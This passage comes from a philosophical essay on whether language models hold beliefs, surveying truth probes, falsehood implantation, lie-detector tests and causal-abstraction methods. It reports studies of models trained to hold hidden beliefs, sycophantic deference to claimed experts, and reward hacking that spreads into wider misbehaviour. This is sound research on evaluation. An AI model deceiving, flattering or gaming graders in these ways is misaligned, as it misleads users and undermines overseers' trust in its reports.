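All the methods scored at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B on the original true and false sentences, but their scores fell as perplexity rose. One method uses only the model's output, comparing the probabilities of the two answers when the model is asked whether a sentence is true. Its scores fell faster (a slope of −0.64) than those of a linear probe on the activations (−0.43). This is independent evidence that the model's own answers got worse along with the probe readings. Negation did not lower the scores of the more flexible of the two retrained probes, and Haller and colleagues conclude that the probes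 caused the earlier failures on negated sentences. This result is weaker than the one from the middle layers of Llama, because a probe trained on sentences with "not" might learn a code that applies only to those sentences.

The typos raise the problem of normal conditions. If the pretraining data determine what is normal, text with high perplexity is abnormal almost by definition, and failures on such text don't count against the model having the belief. But the researcher can then claim only that the model believes things when they appear in familiar words. Most typos don't make people lose track of what they believe, though a typo in a city's name can leave them unsure which city is meant.

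The sharp drop in scores on translated sentences is harder to explain away. Translation didn't measurably raise perplexity, so the French and Spanish sentences were about as familiar to the model as the English ones. A separate French realizer of the same belief wouldn't explain the drop either, because a probe trained on French sentences should find that realizer. Poor translations might explain it, since Haller and colleagues used a machine translation system. Checking the translations by hand and asking the model the same questions in French would show whether it lacked the knowledge in French or the probes missed it.

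The slope also varied widely between models. It was −0.07, nearly flat, for Google's Gemma 3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study. So this fragility isn't inevitable, and making a model bigger doesn't eliminate it. Keeping only the questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual wording didn't help either.

### Places that don't exist

Most truth probes have to classify every sentence as true or false, but a believer can also have no view. For example, someone who has never heard of a town has no opinion about which country it is in.

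Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models with sentences that were true, false or about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Older probes often firmly classified the sentences about invented things as true or false, even when given a way to abstain on unclear readings. A probe with a third category performed better and generalized better to new subjects. It uses every token in the sentence, while most truth probes use only the last.

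This failure seems to reflect a limitation of the older probes, because the better probe found a difference in the same models' activations. It also affects how to interpret a probe's output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a reading of 0.5 might mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't classify the statement.

However, "neither" may not be the right response to an invented sentence. A sensible person who has never heard of Staakess or Marbate might think "Staakess is in Marbate" is probably false, and some models strongly favoured "false" when the researchers asked them directly. Testing the negated sentence could distinguish disbelief from having no view. A model that disbelieves the original should accept "Staakess is not in Marbate", while a model with no view should accept neither sentence.

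Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the models use these directions. They pushed the activations both ways along a direction and recorded the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct continuation, *c*, and of a random one, *r*. The effect specific to truth is

(Δ*c*⁺ − Δ*c*⁻) − (Δ*r*⁺ − Δ*r*⁻),

where + and − are the two pushes. Subtracting the second bracket removes any effect that the push has on words in general. In standardized units, the result was 0.439 for the new probe's "true" direction, 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.155 for Marks and Tegmark's. The middle figure is surprising, because that method did poorly at recognizing truth in new subjects. Apparently a model can make good use of a direction that isn't uniform.

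*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how a model's other beliefs change when researchers count some of these undecided sentences as true. It finds that sentences about invented things generally change those beliefs more than sentences from well-known fiction do. This would be expected if models have settled views about fiction but none about invented things such as Staakess.

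### One truth direction or many

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a direction that is very uniform but that the model doesn't seem to use as a belief.

The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but failed on flattery, where they scored about 0.55. To test flattery, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and gave an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model changed its answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all five kinds and flattery together did well on all of them, so general truth directions do exist, even though training on a single kind doesn't find them.

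The flattering answers may not be lies. Someone who defers to a person with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed their mind, in which case a probe for belief should detect no conflict between the answer and the belief. A probe trained on the flattering answers could identify them almost perfectly, but this would show only that the model's activations differ when it gives them, and they would also differ if the model had sincerely deferred to an expert. Better evidence would come from a later step in the same conversation that depends on the answer, such as a calculation. If the model returns to its original answer there without saying so, it probably never stopped believing it.

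Ying and colleagues then removed the general directions from the activations and found, in what was left, directions that worked for one subject only. They steered a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with both kinds of direction on 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer). On average the narrow directions raised it by 0.05, which improves the odds of the right answer by about 5 per cent, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which worsens them by about 7 per cent. Both effects are small, and the test favoured the narrow directions, since most of them came from factual sentences like those in the questions. Still, if the result holds up, the state that best satisfies uniformity may be a by-product of the probe, which could add up several narrow directions that each affect the model's output and produce a general one that no later layer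 uses.

This would fit poorly with Lewis's treatment of belief as a single state that relates a system to any proposition. The model would have something more like separate belief states for geography and medicine, with different realizers. Whether it counts as having beliefs in general would depend on whether these states combine when a task needs both.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer transformer to give one explanation of why a network that only predicts text would develop a truth direction. In the training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The network first memorized individual facts. Much later it began to separate true statements from false ones, because doing so helped it predict what came next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues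 found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models. On this account, tracking truth can be a function of a state in a predictor, as Herrmann and Levinstein suggested. But the state's function is to estimate how reliable the present text is, so it might follow the text even when the text is wrong.

### Following the conversation

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that readings along truth directions change when a relevant premise comes before the sentence, and that the directions help cause the model's conclusion. This is evidence that the directions function like beliefs, which should respond to relevant premises and affect conclusions. But the readings also shifted after irrelevant text, and sometimes moved the wrong way after relevant text.

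Longer conversations can reverse a reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed to a Gemma model a prewritten role play in which the model's character explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The readings for general factual questions hardly changed, but those for questions related to the conversation flipped, so that false answers looked more factual than true ones.

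Someone who came to believe in chakras would show this pattern, with new opinions about chakras and unchanged opinions about Paris. A good actor playing a believer would show it too, if the probe detects only what is true in the play. Role play is too common to exclude as an abnormal condition. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tries to distinguish belief from role play by giving the model a character from another era and comparing claims that people believed at the time with claims that were false even then.

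Role play has also exposed weaknesses in probes meant to detect lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. When the true and false answers come from different prompts, a probe can succeed by recognizing the character. Using the same prompt for both removes that clue, so these failures are mainly evidence against the probes.

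### Teaching a model something false

Researchers who probe for existing beliefs never know for certain what a model believes. Implanting a belief gives researchers a little more control, because they know which belief they tried to implant.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible news events, some were subtle technical errors, and others were blatant, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The researchers compared three methods: stating the falsehood persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights associated with particular facts, and *synthetic document finetuning*. In the last method, another model writes tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the falsehood for granted, and Llama trains on them along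 with ordinary web pages.

Their tests cover much of the role of belief. They asked a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) for smart-oven code, safety rules for commercial kitchens, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, or having a second model argue against the belief over four turns. Finally, they applied an ordinary truth probe trained on general knowledge and, on a smaller model, a stricter probe trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They tested the stricter probe on facts left out of its training.

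Editing the weights did badly throughout. The other results were as follows.

| | Used in related tasks | Under challenge | Ordinary truth probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | Usually | Often abandoned | Usually reads true | Detects it |
| Trained in, plausible event | Usually | Holds | Reads true | Misses most |
| Trained in, subtle error | Usually | Mostly holds | Reads true | Detects it |
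| Trained in, blatant error | Less often | Often abandoned | Reads true less often | Detects it |

In the first row, a model that has only read the claim in its prompt acts on it, and an ordinary truth probe classifies the claim as true, but the model drops the claim when someone questions it. People treat suppositions in much the same way. The probe therefore doesn't distinguish believing something from going along with it, as Friedman and Duede expected.

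Resisting challenge is a doubtful sign of belief, though, since a person who gives up a false belief after hearing good arguments did believe it before. The debate is therefore weaker evidence than the request to find errors in a text, which gives the model no new reason to change its mind. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Both requests are ordinary, so neither result can be explained away by abnormal conditions. The model's rejection of the law therefore seems to count against its believing it.

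Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens didn't consistently weaken the implanted claims in a test of six falsehoods with Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason in writing. The model sometimes mentioned that the common advice for cakes is 350°F but still settled on the implanted 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues warn that when the stricter probe detects a falsehood, this doesn't prove that the model secretly disbelieves it. The probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have found a trace of the training material. One way to check would be to delete the direction the probe reads and challenge the model again. If the model then held on to the claim more firmly, the direction was probably contributing to doubt, but if nothing changed, it was probably just a trace of the training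 material.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents with the relevant facts in its prompt, so that it would later treat any facts in its prompt as true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the model still abandoned the prompted claims when a user pushed back over several turns, and it did so more than with claims that had been trained in separately.

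*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether implanted beliefs change what a model learns later, which the bakery questions don't measure. When a model learns to get high scores by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, it sometimes starts to behave badly in unrelated ways, as if it had learned that it is a system that cheats. Telling the model during this training that such exploits are acceptable prevents the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent it in advance, using synthetic documents that presented the exploits as acceptable. The models came to describe the exploits favourably, including their own, but still became badly behaved after learning to exploit the grading. The documents could influence later learning when they added a new association, but not reliably when they had to override an existing one.

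Whether this counts against the models having the belief depends on which laws are part of the belief's functional role. Common-sense psychology has no platitude about how an opinion about cheating should affect later learning. But we can reasonably expect that a person who sincerely thinks something is harmless won't feel corrupted by doing it. The implanted opinion changed what these models said about the exploits but did not have that further effect.

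### Checking a hidden belief

To test a lie detector properly, researchers need a model that believes one thing and says another. Training a model to hold a new belief doesn't automatically give them one, because they still have to check that the model has the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this is about as hard as checking whether any model has any belief, and that role play and sensitivity to context cause the same problems in both cases.

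In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and used the reasoning they wrote before answering as independent evidence to confirm that they held them. Cooney also checked that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. Across 31 models prompted to lie, four detectors had done better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, three of the detectors (two probes and one based on output probabilities) did much worse. The fourth, a judge that read the written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82.

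The probes' failure is hard to dismiss here, because the evidence for the hidden beliefs didn't come from a probe. But Cooney notes that the comparison favours the judge, since checking the models by their written reasoning selects for beliefs that appear there. A model whose belief didn't appear in its reasoning would have failed the check, so the 0.82 figure doesn't measure how well the judge would do with such a model.

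## Testing causal roles by intervention

Most of the steering experiments on truth directions checked only that the output moved in roughly the expected direction. A stricter test is to predict the output itself.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces this test with a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two digits and then the third, as a person might by hand. The corresponding causal model has one intermediate variable, *S* = *x* + *y*, and outputs *S* + *z*. If the hypothesis is right, some location L in the network plays the role of *S*.

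To find out, researchers use an *interchange intervention*, a kind of patching. They run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at L with the one the network computes there for a source input, say (4, 5, 6). *S* is 4 + 5 = 9 for the source, and *z* is still 3, so the causal model predicts an output of 12 instead of 6.

This tests both the causes and the effects that make up a functional role, whereas steering tests only the effects. The network gives 12 only if the source digits set the activation at L correctly and that activation then has the right effect on the output.

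Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, measure success by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. For a set *P* of pairs, each with a base *b* and a source *s*, it is

IIA = (1/|*P*|) Σ 1[N(*b*; L ← *s*) = C(*b*; *S* ← *s*)].

Here N is the network's output for *b* after the swap at L, C is the causal model's output after the same swap at *S*, and 1[…] is 1 if N and C agree and 0 if they don't. The adder has 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million pairs.

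Suppose three networks all correctly add *x*, *y* and *z*, and we swap one unit in each. In the first network, the swapped unit holds *x* + *y*, another unit holds *z*, and the output adds them. In the second, the swapped unit holds *x* + *z* and the other unit holds *y*. The third is based on an example that Geiger and Lu's group used to argue against probes. Its swapped unit holds *x* + *y*, but the output comes entirely from a different unit, which holds the total.

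| What the swapped unit holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | IIA over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prediction of the causal model* | 12 | 12 | |
| *x* + *y*, which the output uses | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| *x* + *z*, which the output uses | 12 | 15 | 0.067 |
| *x* + *y*, which nothing uses | 6 | 6 | 0.067 |

A probe would read *x* + *y* perfectly from the idle unit, but the swap shows that the unit has no effect on the output. One successful swap proves little, since the unit with *x* + *z* passes the swap with (4, 5, 6) by luck, because 4 + 6 + 2 also gives the predicted output of 12. The idle unit's few successes come from pairs in which *x* + *y* is the same for both inputs, so the causal model predicts no change. The idle unit scores zero if we count only pairs for which the causal model predicts a change.

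A causal model is a *causal abstraction* of a network if each variable in the model can be matched with a separate part of the network, so that intervening on the variable and intervening on the matching part always have corresponding effects. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers studying large language models aim in practice for approximate causal abstraction.

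The causal model resembles the theory in a Ramsey–Lewis definition. Its variables take the place of the mental terms, and the parts of the network that match them are the realizers. The accuracy measures how closely those parts fit the theory.

Researchers could test the adder on all million pairs and establish a law that has no exceptions and so needs no hedge, but they can't test a language model on every input. A positive result for a language model means that changing X changed Y as predicted in, say, 93 per cent of the swaps tried on a certain set of prompts. This is a generalization with a stated range, as Woodward recommends, and it doesn't cover what happens outside that range.

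### From digits to sentences

Geiger and Lu's group also tested BERT, an early transformer, on the harder task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "no angry baker eats no bread" contradicts "every baker eats no bread". After training, BERT was right 88 per cent of the time on a difficult test, compared with 46 per cent for an LSTM, an older type of network.

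Their causal model compares matching parts of the two sentences, such as the phrases for what the bakers eat, and combines the results. The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly and tried every swap between them. They then looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the output the causal model predicted. For almost every variable in the causal model, this group was a substantial part of the 1,000 for BERT and much smaller for the LSTM. Using probes, the researchers found the relation between the object phrases in nearly every place they looked, but swaps showed that BERT used it in only a few of them.

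Choosing the examples after seeing which swaps succeed is a little like adding exceptions to a claim each time it fails, because any causal model will fit some group of examples. The comparison with the LSTM helps, since the same procedure found much less there. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could describe what the successful examples have in common and then repeat the test on new examples of that kind.

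### Rocks and recodings

In 1988 Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism, argued that any ordinary object, even a rock, implements every program of a simple kind. Suppose someone puts two nickels into Block's Coke machine, and it goes from S1 to S2 and back to S1. Meanwhile, a rock warming in the sun passes through three slightly different physical states. If we call the first and third states S1 and the second S2, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the machine.

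Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a program only if it would also have behaved as the program specifies in other circumstances. If the first coin had been a dime instead of a nickel, the Coke machine would have stayed in S1, but no change to the rock corresponds to putting in a dime. He also required that the components of a complex state correspond to separate parts of the object, and that those parts have the right causal relations to one another.

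Interchange interventions test this sort of counterfactual. Whether they escape Putnam's argument depends on what may count as a part of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that learned to report whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural causal model checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers found no sets of units that corresponded to the model's variables, but they found directions that did after rotating the coordinates of the activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after a suitable *translation*, a reversible recoding of its activations.

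The adder with the idle unit shows why the word "suitable" matters so much. For the base (1, 2, 3), the idle unit holds 3 and the unit with the total holds 6. Suppose we recode these as the idle unit's value and the difference between the units, which gives 3 and 3. For the source (4, 5, 6), the same recoding gives 9 and 6. Swapping only the first number gives 9 and 3, which translates back to 9 in the idle unit and 12 in the other. The output is now 12, as predicted, and the same procedure gives the predicted output for all million pairs. The idle unit still has no effect of its own. The output changes because keeping the difference fixed means that the other unit must change by the same amount as the idle unit. Rotations can't do this here, but this recoding is still linear.

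Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any recoding is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that some activation at each layer would produce each possible output. The idea behind the result is roughly this:

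1. If an activation keeps all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated recoding can work out which input produced it.
2. The recoding can therefore contain the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input.
3. After a swap, it can pick an activation that makes the network produce whatever output the algorithm predicts.

The recoding does the work, and the network only has to carry out the last step.

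Sutter and colleagues also trained such recodings on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after a sentence introducing Juana and Kristi. The causal model had a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible recoding, accuracy reached 100 per cent even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear recodings came close to that only in the fully trained version of the largest model, and their accuracy rose during training much as the model's own performance did.

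For beliefs, this would mean that if researchers allowed any recoding, they could find a state for "the bridge is open" in a network that had learned no English. Empty hedges created an older version of this problem by allowing the state after a comma to count as that belief.

Allowing only linear recodings would block the proof. But Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no principled reason to think networks encode everything linearly, and there is good evidence that some features are encoded in other ways. Researchers may therefore miss real states if they allow only linear recodings, but without that restriction they may find states that the network doesn't have.

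Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to keep the weak definition of implementation and set a stricter standard for explanation. They argue that an algorithm explains a network's success only if it also helps predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to match the algorithm to the network. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she does this by checking whether each pair matches and comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she can tell up from down but still fails, her internal state stood at most for sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

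This requirement excludes at least some of the artificial matches. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible recoding had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training examples. For the bridge model, researchers could fit a recoding on conversations about cars and one bridge, then test it on conversations about ambulances and a different bridge. They would still have to choose a range, because they must decide how different the new conversations should be.

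### More than one explanation

Sometimes several causal models pass the test without any elaborate recoding. For example, a network could add three digits by copying *x*, *y* and *z* into three units and then summing them all at once. If we treat the first two units as one part and swap them together, the output is *x*′ + *y*′ + *z*, where *x*′ and *y*′ come from the source, as we would expect if the network added the first two digits first. If we swap the last two units together, the output is *x* + *y*′ + *z*′, which fits the hypothesis that it adds the last two first. Both hypotheses score 1, even though the network never computes either partial sum.

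Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Inside it, they found 85 smaller networks that each computed XOR perfectly alone. Each smaller network had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. When they started instead from two possible algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and parts of the network, including some for each algorithm.

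The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match.

Lewis originally held that a theory's terms refer only if the theory has a unique fit, so the terms of these algorithms would refer to nothing in most of the networks. His later view, that such terms are indeterminate, seems more reasonable. But the XOR theory is very short, and Lewis expected stronger theories to have fewer fits. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates in parallel, the number of explanations did fall with each added gate, up to four. A language model uses its belief-like state about the bridge in many tasks, and a theory that covers them all should fit fewer candidates than a theory of XOR.

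We don't know whether it would fit only one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

They suggest that having several explanations may not matter if each lets researchers predict and control the network. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that each network has one ideal explanation, given by the structures it learned, and that an explanation is faithful only if its intermediate steps match the activations at each layer. On their view, both explanations of the copying adder are unfaithful, since no unit holds a partial sum.

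A functionalist can take a position between these two. If two candidates for the belief that the bridge is open always match and have the same effects, it hardly matters which of them is the realizer. If they sometimes differ, researchers should find a prompt where one indicates "open" and the other "closed", and check which one the advice is consistent with. This is easier in a network than in a brain, because researchers can search thousands of prompts and intervene on each candidate separately.

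### Pathways that normally do nothing

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activations along a direction can produce the expected output for the wrong reason. According to Lin and Liu's (2026) summary of the finding in *Position*, the behaviour may not depend on the direction that researchers patched. The intervention can instead activate a *dormant pathway*, a part of the network that could affect the output but normally doesn't.

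We can build an adder in which one unit holds the total, *x* + *y*, and determines the output. An idle unit also holds *x* + *y* but does not affect the output. A dormant unit is always 0, but if it had any other value, the network would add twice that value to the output.

A researcher can swap activations along the direction halfway between the idle unit and the dormant one. For the base (1, 2, 3) the two units hold 3 and 0, and for the source (4, 5, 6) they hold 9 and 0. The swap adds half the difference between 9 and 3 to each of the base's units, so they now hold 6 and 3. The dormant unit then adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the original output of 6, giving 12. The swap produces the predicted output for every pair, so the accuracy is 1, and the only recoding is a rotation by 45 degrees. Yet the idle unit never affects the output, and the dormant unit affects it only when a researcher intervenes.

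According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended the method partly by pointing out that its explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the network. This is a good reply if the aim is control, since someone who wants a model to recommend the ring road may not care which pathway the intervention uses. But it is a poor defence for someone who wants to find out what the model believes, because the role of a belief includes what it does when nobody interferes. Swapping each unit separately would reveal the trick in our adder, since neither swap would change the output.

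Checking whether the edited activation ever occurs would also distinguish the two cases. The dormant unit is 0 for all 1,000 inputs, so the network never produces a value of 3 there. When we set the sum to 9 in the ordinary adder, with *z* = 3, we get exactly the activation for (4, 5, 3). In real networks the difference is less clear, because few directions are perfectly constant.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues address part of this problem in their definition. For interchange interventions, an internal part of the network has a meaning in the causal model only when some input produces its value, which excludes a push of strength 40, for example. But a swap can still combine values that never occur together, so the whole activation may not be natural, as the dormant unit shows. In the bridge model, the activation for the last word might carry "closed" while the activations for earlier words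 still carry "open", and later layers can use those earlier activations. Researchers can make such mismatches less likely by using two prompts that differ only in whether the bridge is open, and by swapping at every position where the information appears.

Ignoring every unnatural activation would be too strict, because functional roles also cover inputs that a system could receive but never does, such as a dime that nobody puts into the Coke machine. But if no possible text could produce an activation, what the network would do with it seems irrelevant to whether the network has a belief.

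### Assumptions behind causal claims

Lin and Liu think researchers should state the assumptions that connect an intervention to a causal conclusion, as economists do. Someone who infers from a swap that a state causes the advice assumes, among other things, that the swap didn't activate a dormant pathway. Someone who relies on a high IIA after a computer search for the right direction assumes that the search found a real match, not an accidental one. A high IIA doesn't test either assumption.

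A review of ten well-known papers on the inner workings of neural networks found that none had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a measure of success as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions the claim needs, and three more did so with caveats. The other two kept the measure and the assumptions separate, and both were mainly about how interpretability methods fail.

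A larger check of 30 papers gave similar results, but the two people who classified the papers had only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. Their finding that none of the 30 had a section on assumptions is therefore weak evidence about the papers' main texts. The classifiers also often disagreed about what counted as stating an assumption. Depending on how they settled disagreements, Lin and Liu report that either 19 or 26 papers substituted a measure of success for an argument. The ten papers were not a random sample either. Still, the audit supports the modest conclusion that readers often have to work out for themselves what a causal claim about a network assumes.

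The assumptions behind a claim about belief would include the choice of normal conditions. If researchers report that swapping the "open" state changes the bridge model's advice 93 per cent of the time, readers also need to know which prompts the researchers used, what the failures had in common, and whether intervening on unrelated directions changed the advice as often.

### Whether beliefs can act separately

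William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that some networks couldn't contain beliefs, because they store all their information together. According to common sense, a person can have two reasons to do something and act on only one of them. Alice might go to her office only because she believes she can send e-mail from there, even though she also wants to talk to her assistant and believes he is there. This requires that one belief can cause an action while the other plays no part in it.

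They trained a small network to classify 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It had only four hidden units. Their argument was, in outline:

1. Common sense says that beliefs are separate states, each of which can cause an action without the others.
2. In this network, the same weights store all 16 answers, and all of them take part in every calculation.
3. So it makes no sense to ask which stored sentence caused a particular output.
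4. If human memory works like this network, people have no beliefs of the kind common sense describes.

They added that another network could learn the same sentences with quite different weights, and the two networks would then have nothing in common that a psychologist could call the belief that dogs have fur.

According to Barez and colleagues, the idea that a network might spread a concept over many units goes back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. But states that share all their units can still act separately. Suppose an adder holds the sum *S* = *x* + *y* and the third digit *z* in two units, as the mixtures 0.8*S* − 0.6*z* and 0.6*S* + 0.8*z*. Both units depend on all three digits. For our usual base and source, swapping one unit gives an output of 6.6, and swapping the other gives 14.4. The direction (0.8, 0.6) carries *S* alone, so swapping along it leaves *z* unchanged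 and gives exactly 12.

Training can produce something similar, as it did in the network that compares pairs of objects. Its directions matched the causal model even though its units didn't. So separate causes can share units, at least in activations.

Interchange interventions can also test the question about Alice. Suppose the bridge model has read that the bridge is open and that the ring road is flooded, and it recommends the bridge. Researchers could change "open" to "closed" while leaving "flooded" alone, then change "flooded" to "dry" while leaving "open" alone. If only the change to "closed" alters the advice, the model relied on the bridge being open. If neither change alters the advice alone but both together do, each state was enough without the other. If no intervention can change one state without changing the other, Ramsey, Stich and Garon would be right about this model.

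A functionalist can answer their point about different networks: two networks with different weights can have the same causal abstraction, and a psychologist could say this is what the networks share. The strength of this answer depends on the limits placed on recodings, because without limits every network that can do a task shares every algorithm for it.

The evidence is weaker for standing beliefs, which were the original target. Slocum and colleagues got poor results from editing weights, which might mean that facts are not stored in separate places in the weights, or just that the editing method was crude.

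Activations also may not divide into one definite set of features. Lin and Liu report an experiment by Patrick Leask and colleagues with sparse autoencoders, the tool that found the Golden Gate Bridge unit. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, and features from larger autoencoders often broke down into combinations of features from smaller ones. So the number of separate states a researcher finds can depend on the size of the autoencoder. Some of those states may still act separately, and a researcher can test whether a proposed state for the open bridge changes the advice independently of the state for the flooded road, whichever autoencoder it came from.

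## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

According to *interpretationism*, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed, a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. The system doesn't need a particular part that plays the role of a belief, which is what interchange interventions test for. Dennett often used the example of a chess computer. Someone who wants to beat it will do better by assuming that it wants to win and knows which of its pieces are under attack than by studying its circuits. Dennett held that if attributing beliefs and desires to a system reliably predicts what it does, the system really has them.

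If that is right, it no longer matters whether the bridge model's belief is located in one layer or spread over ten, or how many features an autoencoder finds. An observer can predict the model's advice to drivers, cyclists and people with noon appointments by assuming that it believes the bridge is open and wants drivers to arrive quickly, and this predictive success would be enough to make the attribution true.

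*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied this view to ChatGPT. They attribute to it the desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus whatever goals the prompt adds. They look for sets of beliefs and desires that predict accurately, cover a lot of behaviour and are simple enough to use. On their definition, the attribution only has to predict the system's actions "sufficiently well", which serves the same purpose as "other things being equal" in hedged laws. One missed prediction among thousands, like the one about the heavy truck, leaves the attribution about as useful as before. But someone still has to decide which predictions to count and how many must succeed.

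Predicting behaviour in this way works only if the system is fairly rational. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Davidson and Lewis both treated coherence as a precondition for having any beliefs. On Davidson and Lewis's view, a model has no beliefs if it calls the bridge open in one answer and closed in the next without any new information, and contradicts itself in this way on every subject.

*How Beliefs are like Colors* (Curry 2021) defends a version of interpretationism on which beliefs exist only relative to those who attribute them. Curry thinks a creature's dispositions make it a believer only in a world that also contains belief attributors, much as wood is nutritious for termites but not for people, although its chemistry is the same for both. Curry distinguishes these everyday beliefs from the inner states that cognitive scientists also call beliefs. A researcher could accept this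 and still look for truth directions, but would then be studying something other than what a driver means by "it thinks the bridge is open".

### Dispositions with exceptions

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* also defines belief by its surface features, which include feelings and thoughts as well as behaviour. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think less of a friend's taste after seeing the friend in a pair. Neurons and inner architecture are not part of the definition. Schwitzgebel compares belief to a personality trait. Extraverts have brains that make them sociable, but being an extravert is just being disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways.

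Schwitzgebel acknowledges that these dispositions hold only *ceteris paribus*. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous may keep quiet when a sensitive friend is proud of a new pair. She might even wear them to put off a suitor, precisely because she finds them hideous, so the disposition to wear them on such an occasion is part of having the belief. Nobody could list all these dispositions in advance, but Schwitzgebel thinks ordinary speakers can recognize new ones and agree about them well enough.

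This handles the heavy truck well, because we would expect a model to choose the ring road if it takes the bridge to be open but too weak for trucks. It helps less with typos and negated sentences. Everyone accepts that a paralysed man has an excuse for showing no sign of what he believes, but speakers have had little practice in deciding which failures to excuse in a network.

On Schwitzgebel's preferred version, a system with no conscious experience could at best be a borderline believer. Since people may disagree about AI consciousness for a long time, Schwitzgebel suggests the word "belief\*" for the pattern without its conscious part, and expects people to drop the asterisk in speech.

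*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a simpler condition for belief from Schwitzgebel, that a language model consistently outputs P, or text that agrees with P, when asked directly about it. In the paper's tests, larger Mistral models tended to give more coherent answers. But consistent answers to direct questions may not carry over to anything else a model does, and a belief should also affect decisions.

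### The look-up table

In 1981 Block described a machine meant to show that no amount of the right behaviour is enough to make something intelligent. The argument applies equally well to belief.

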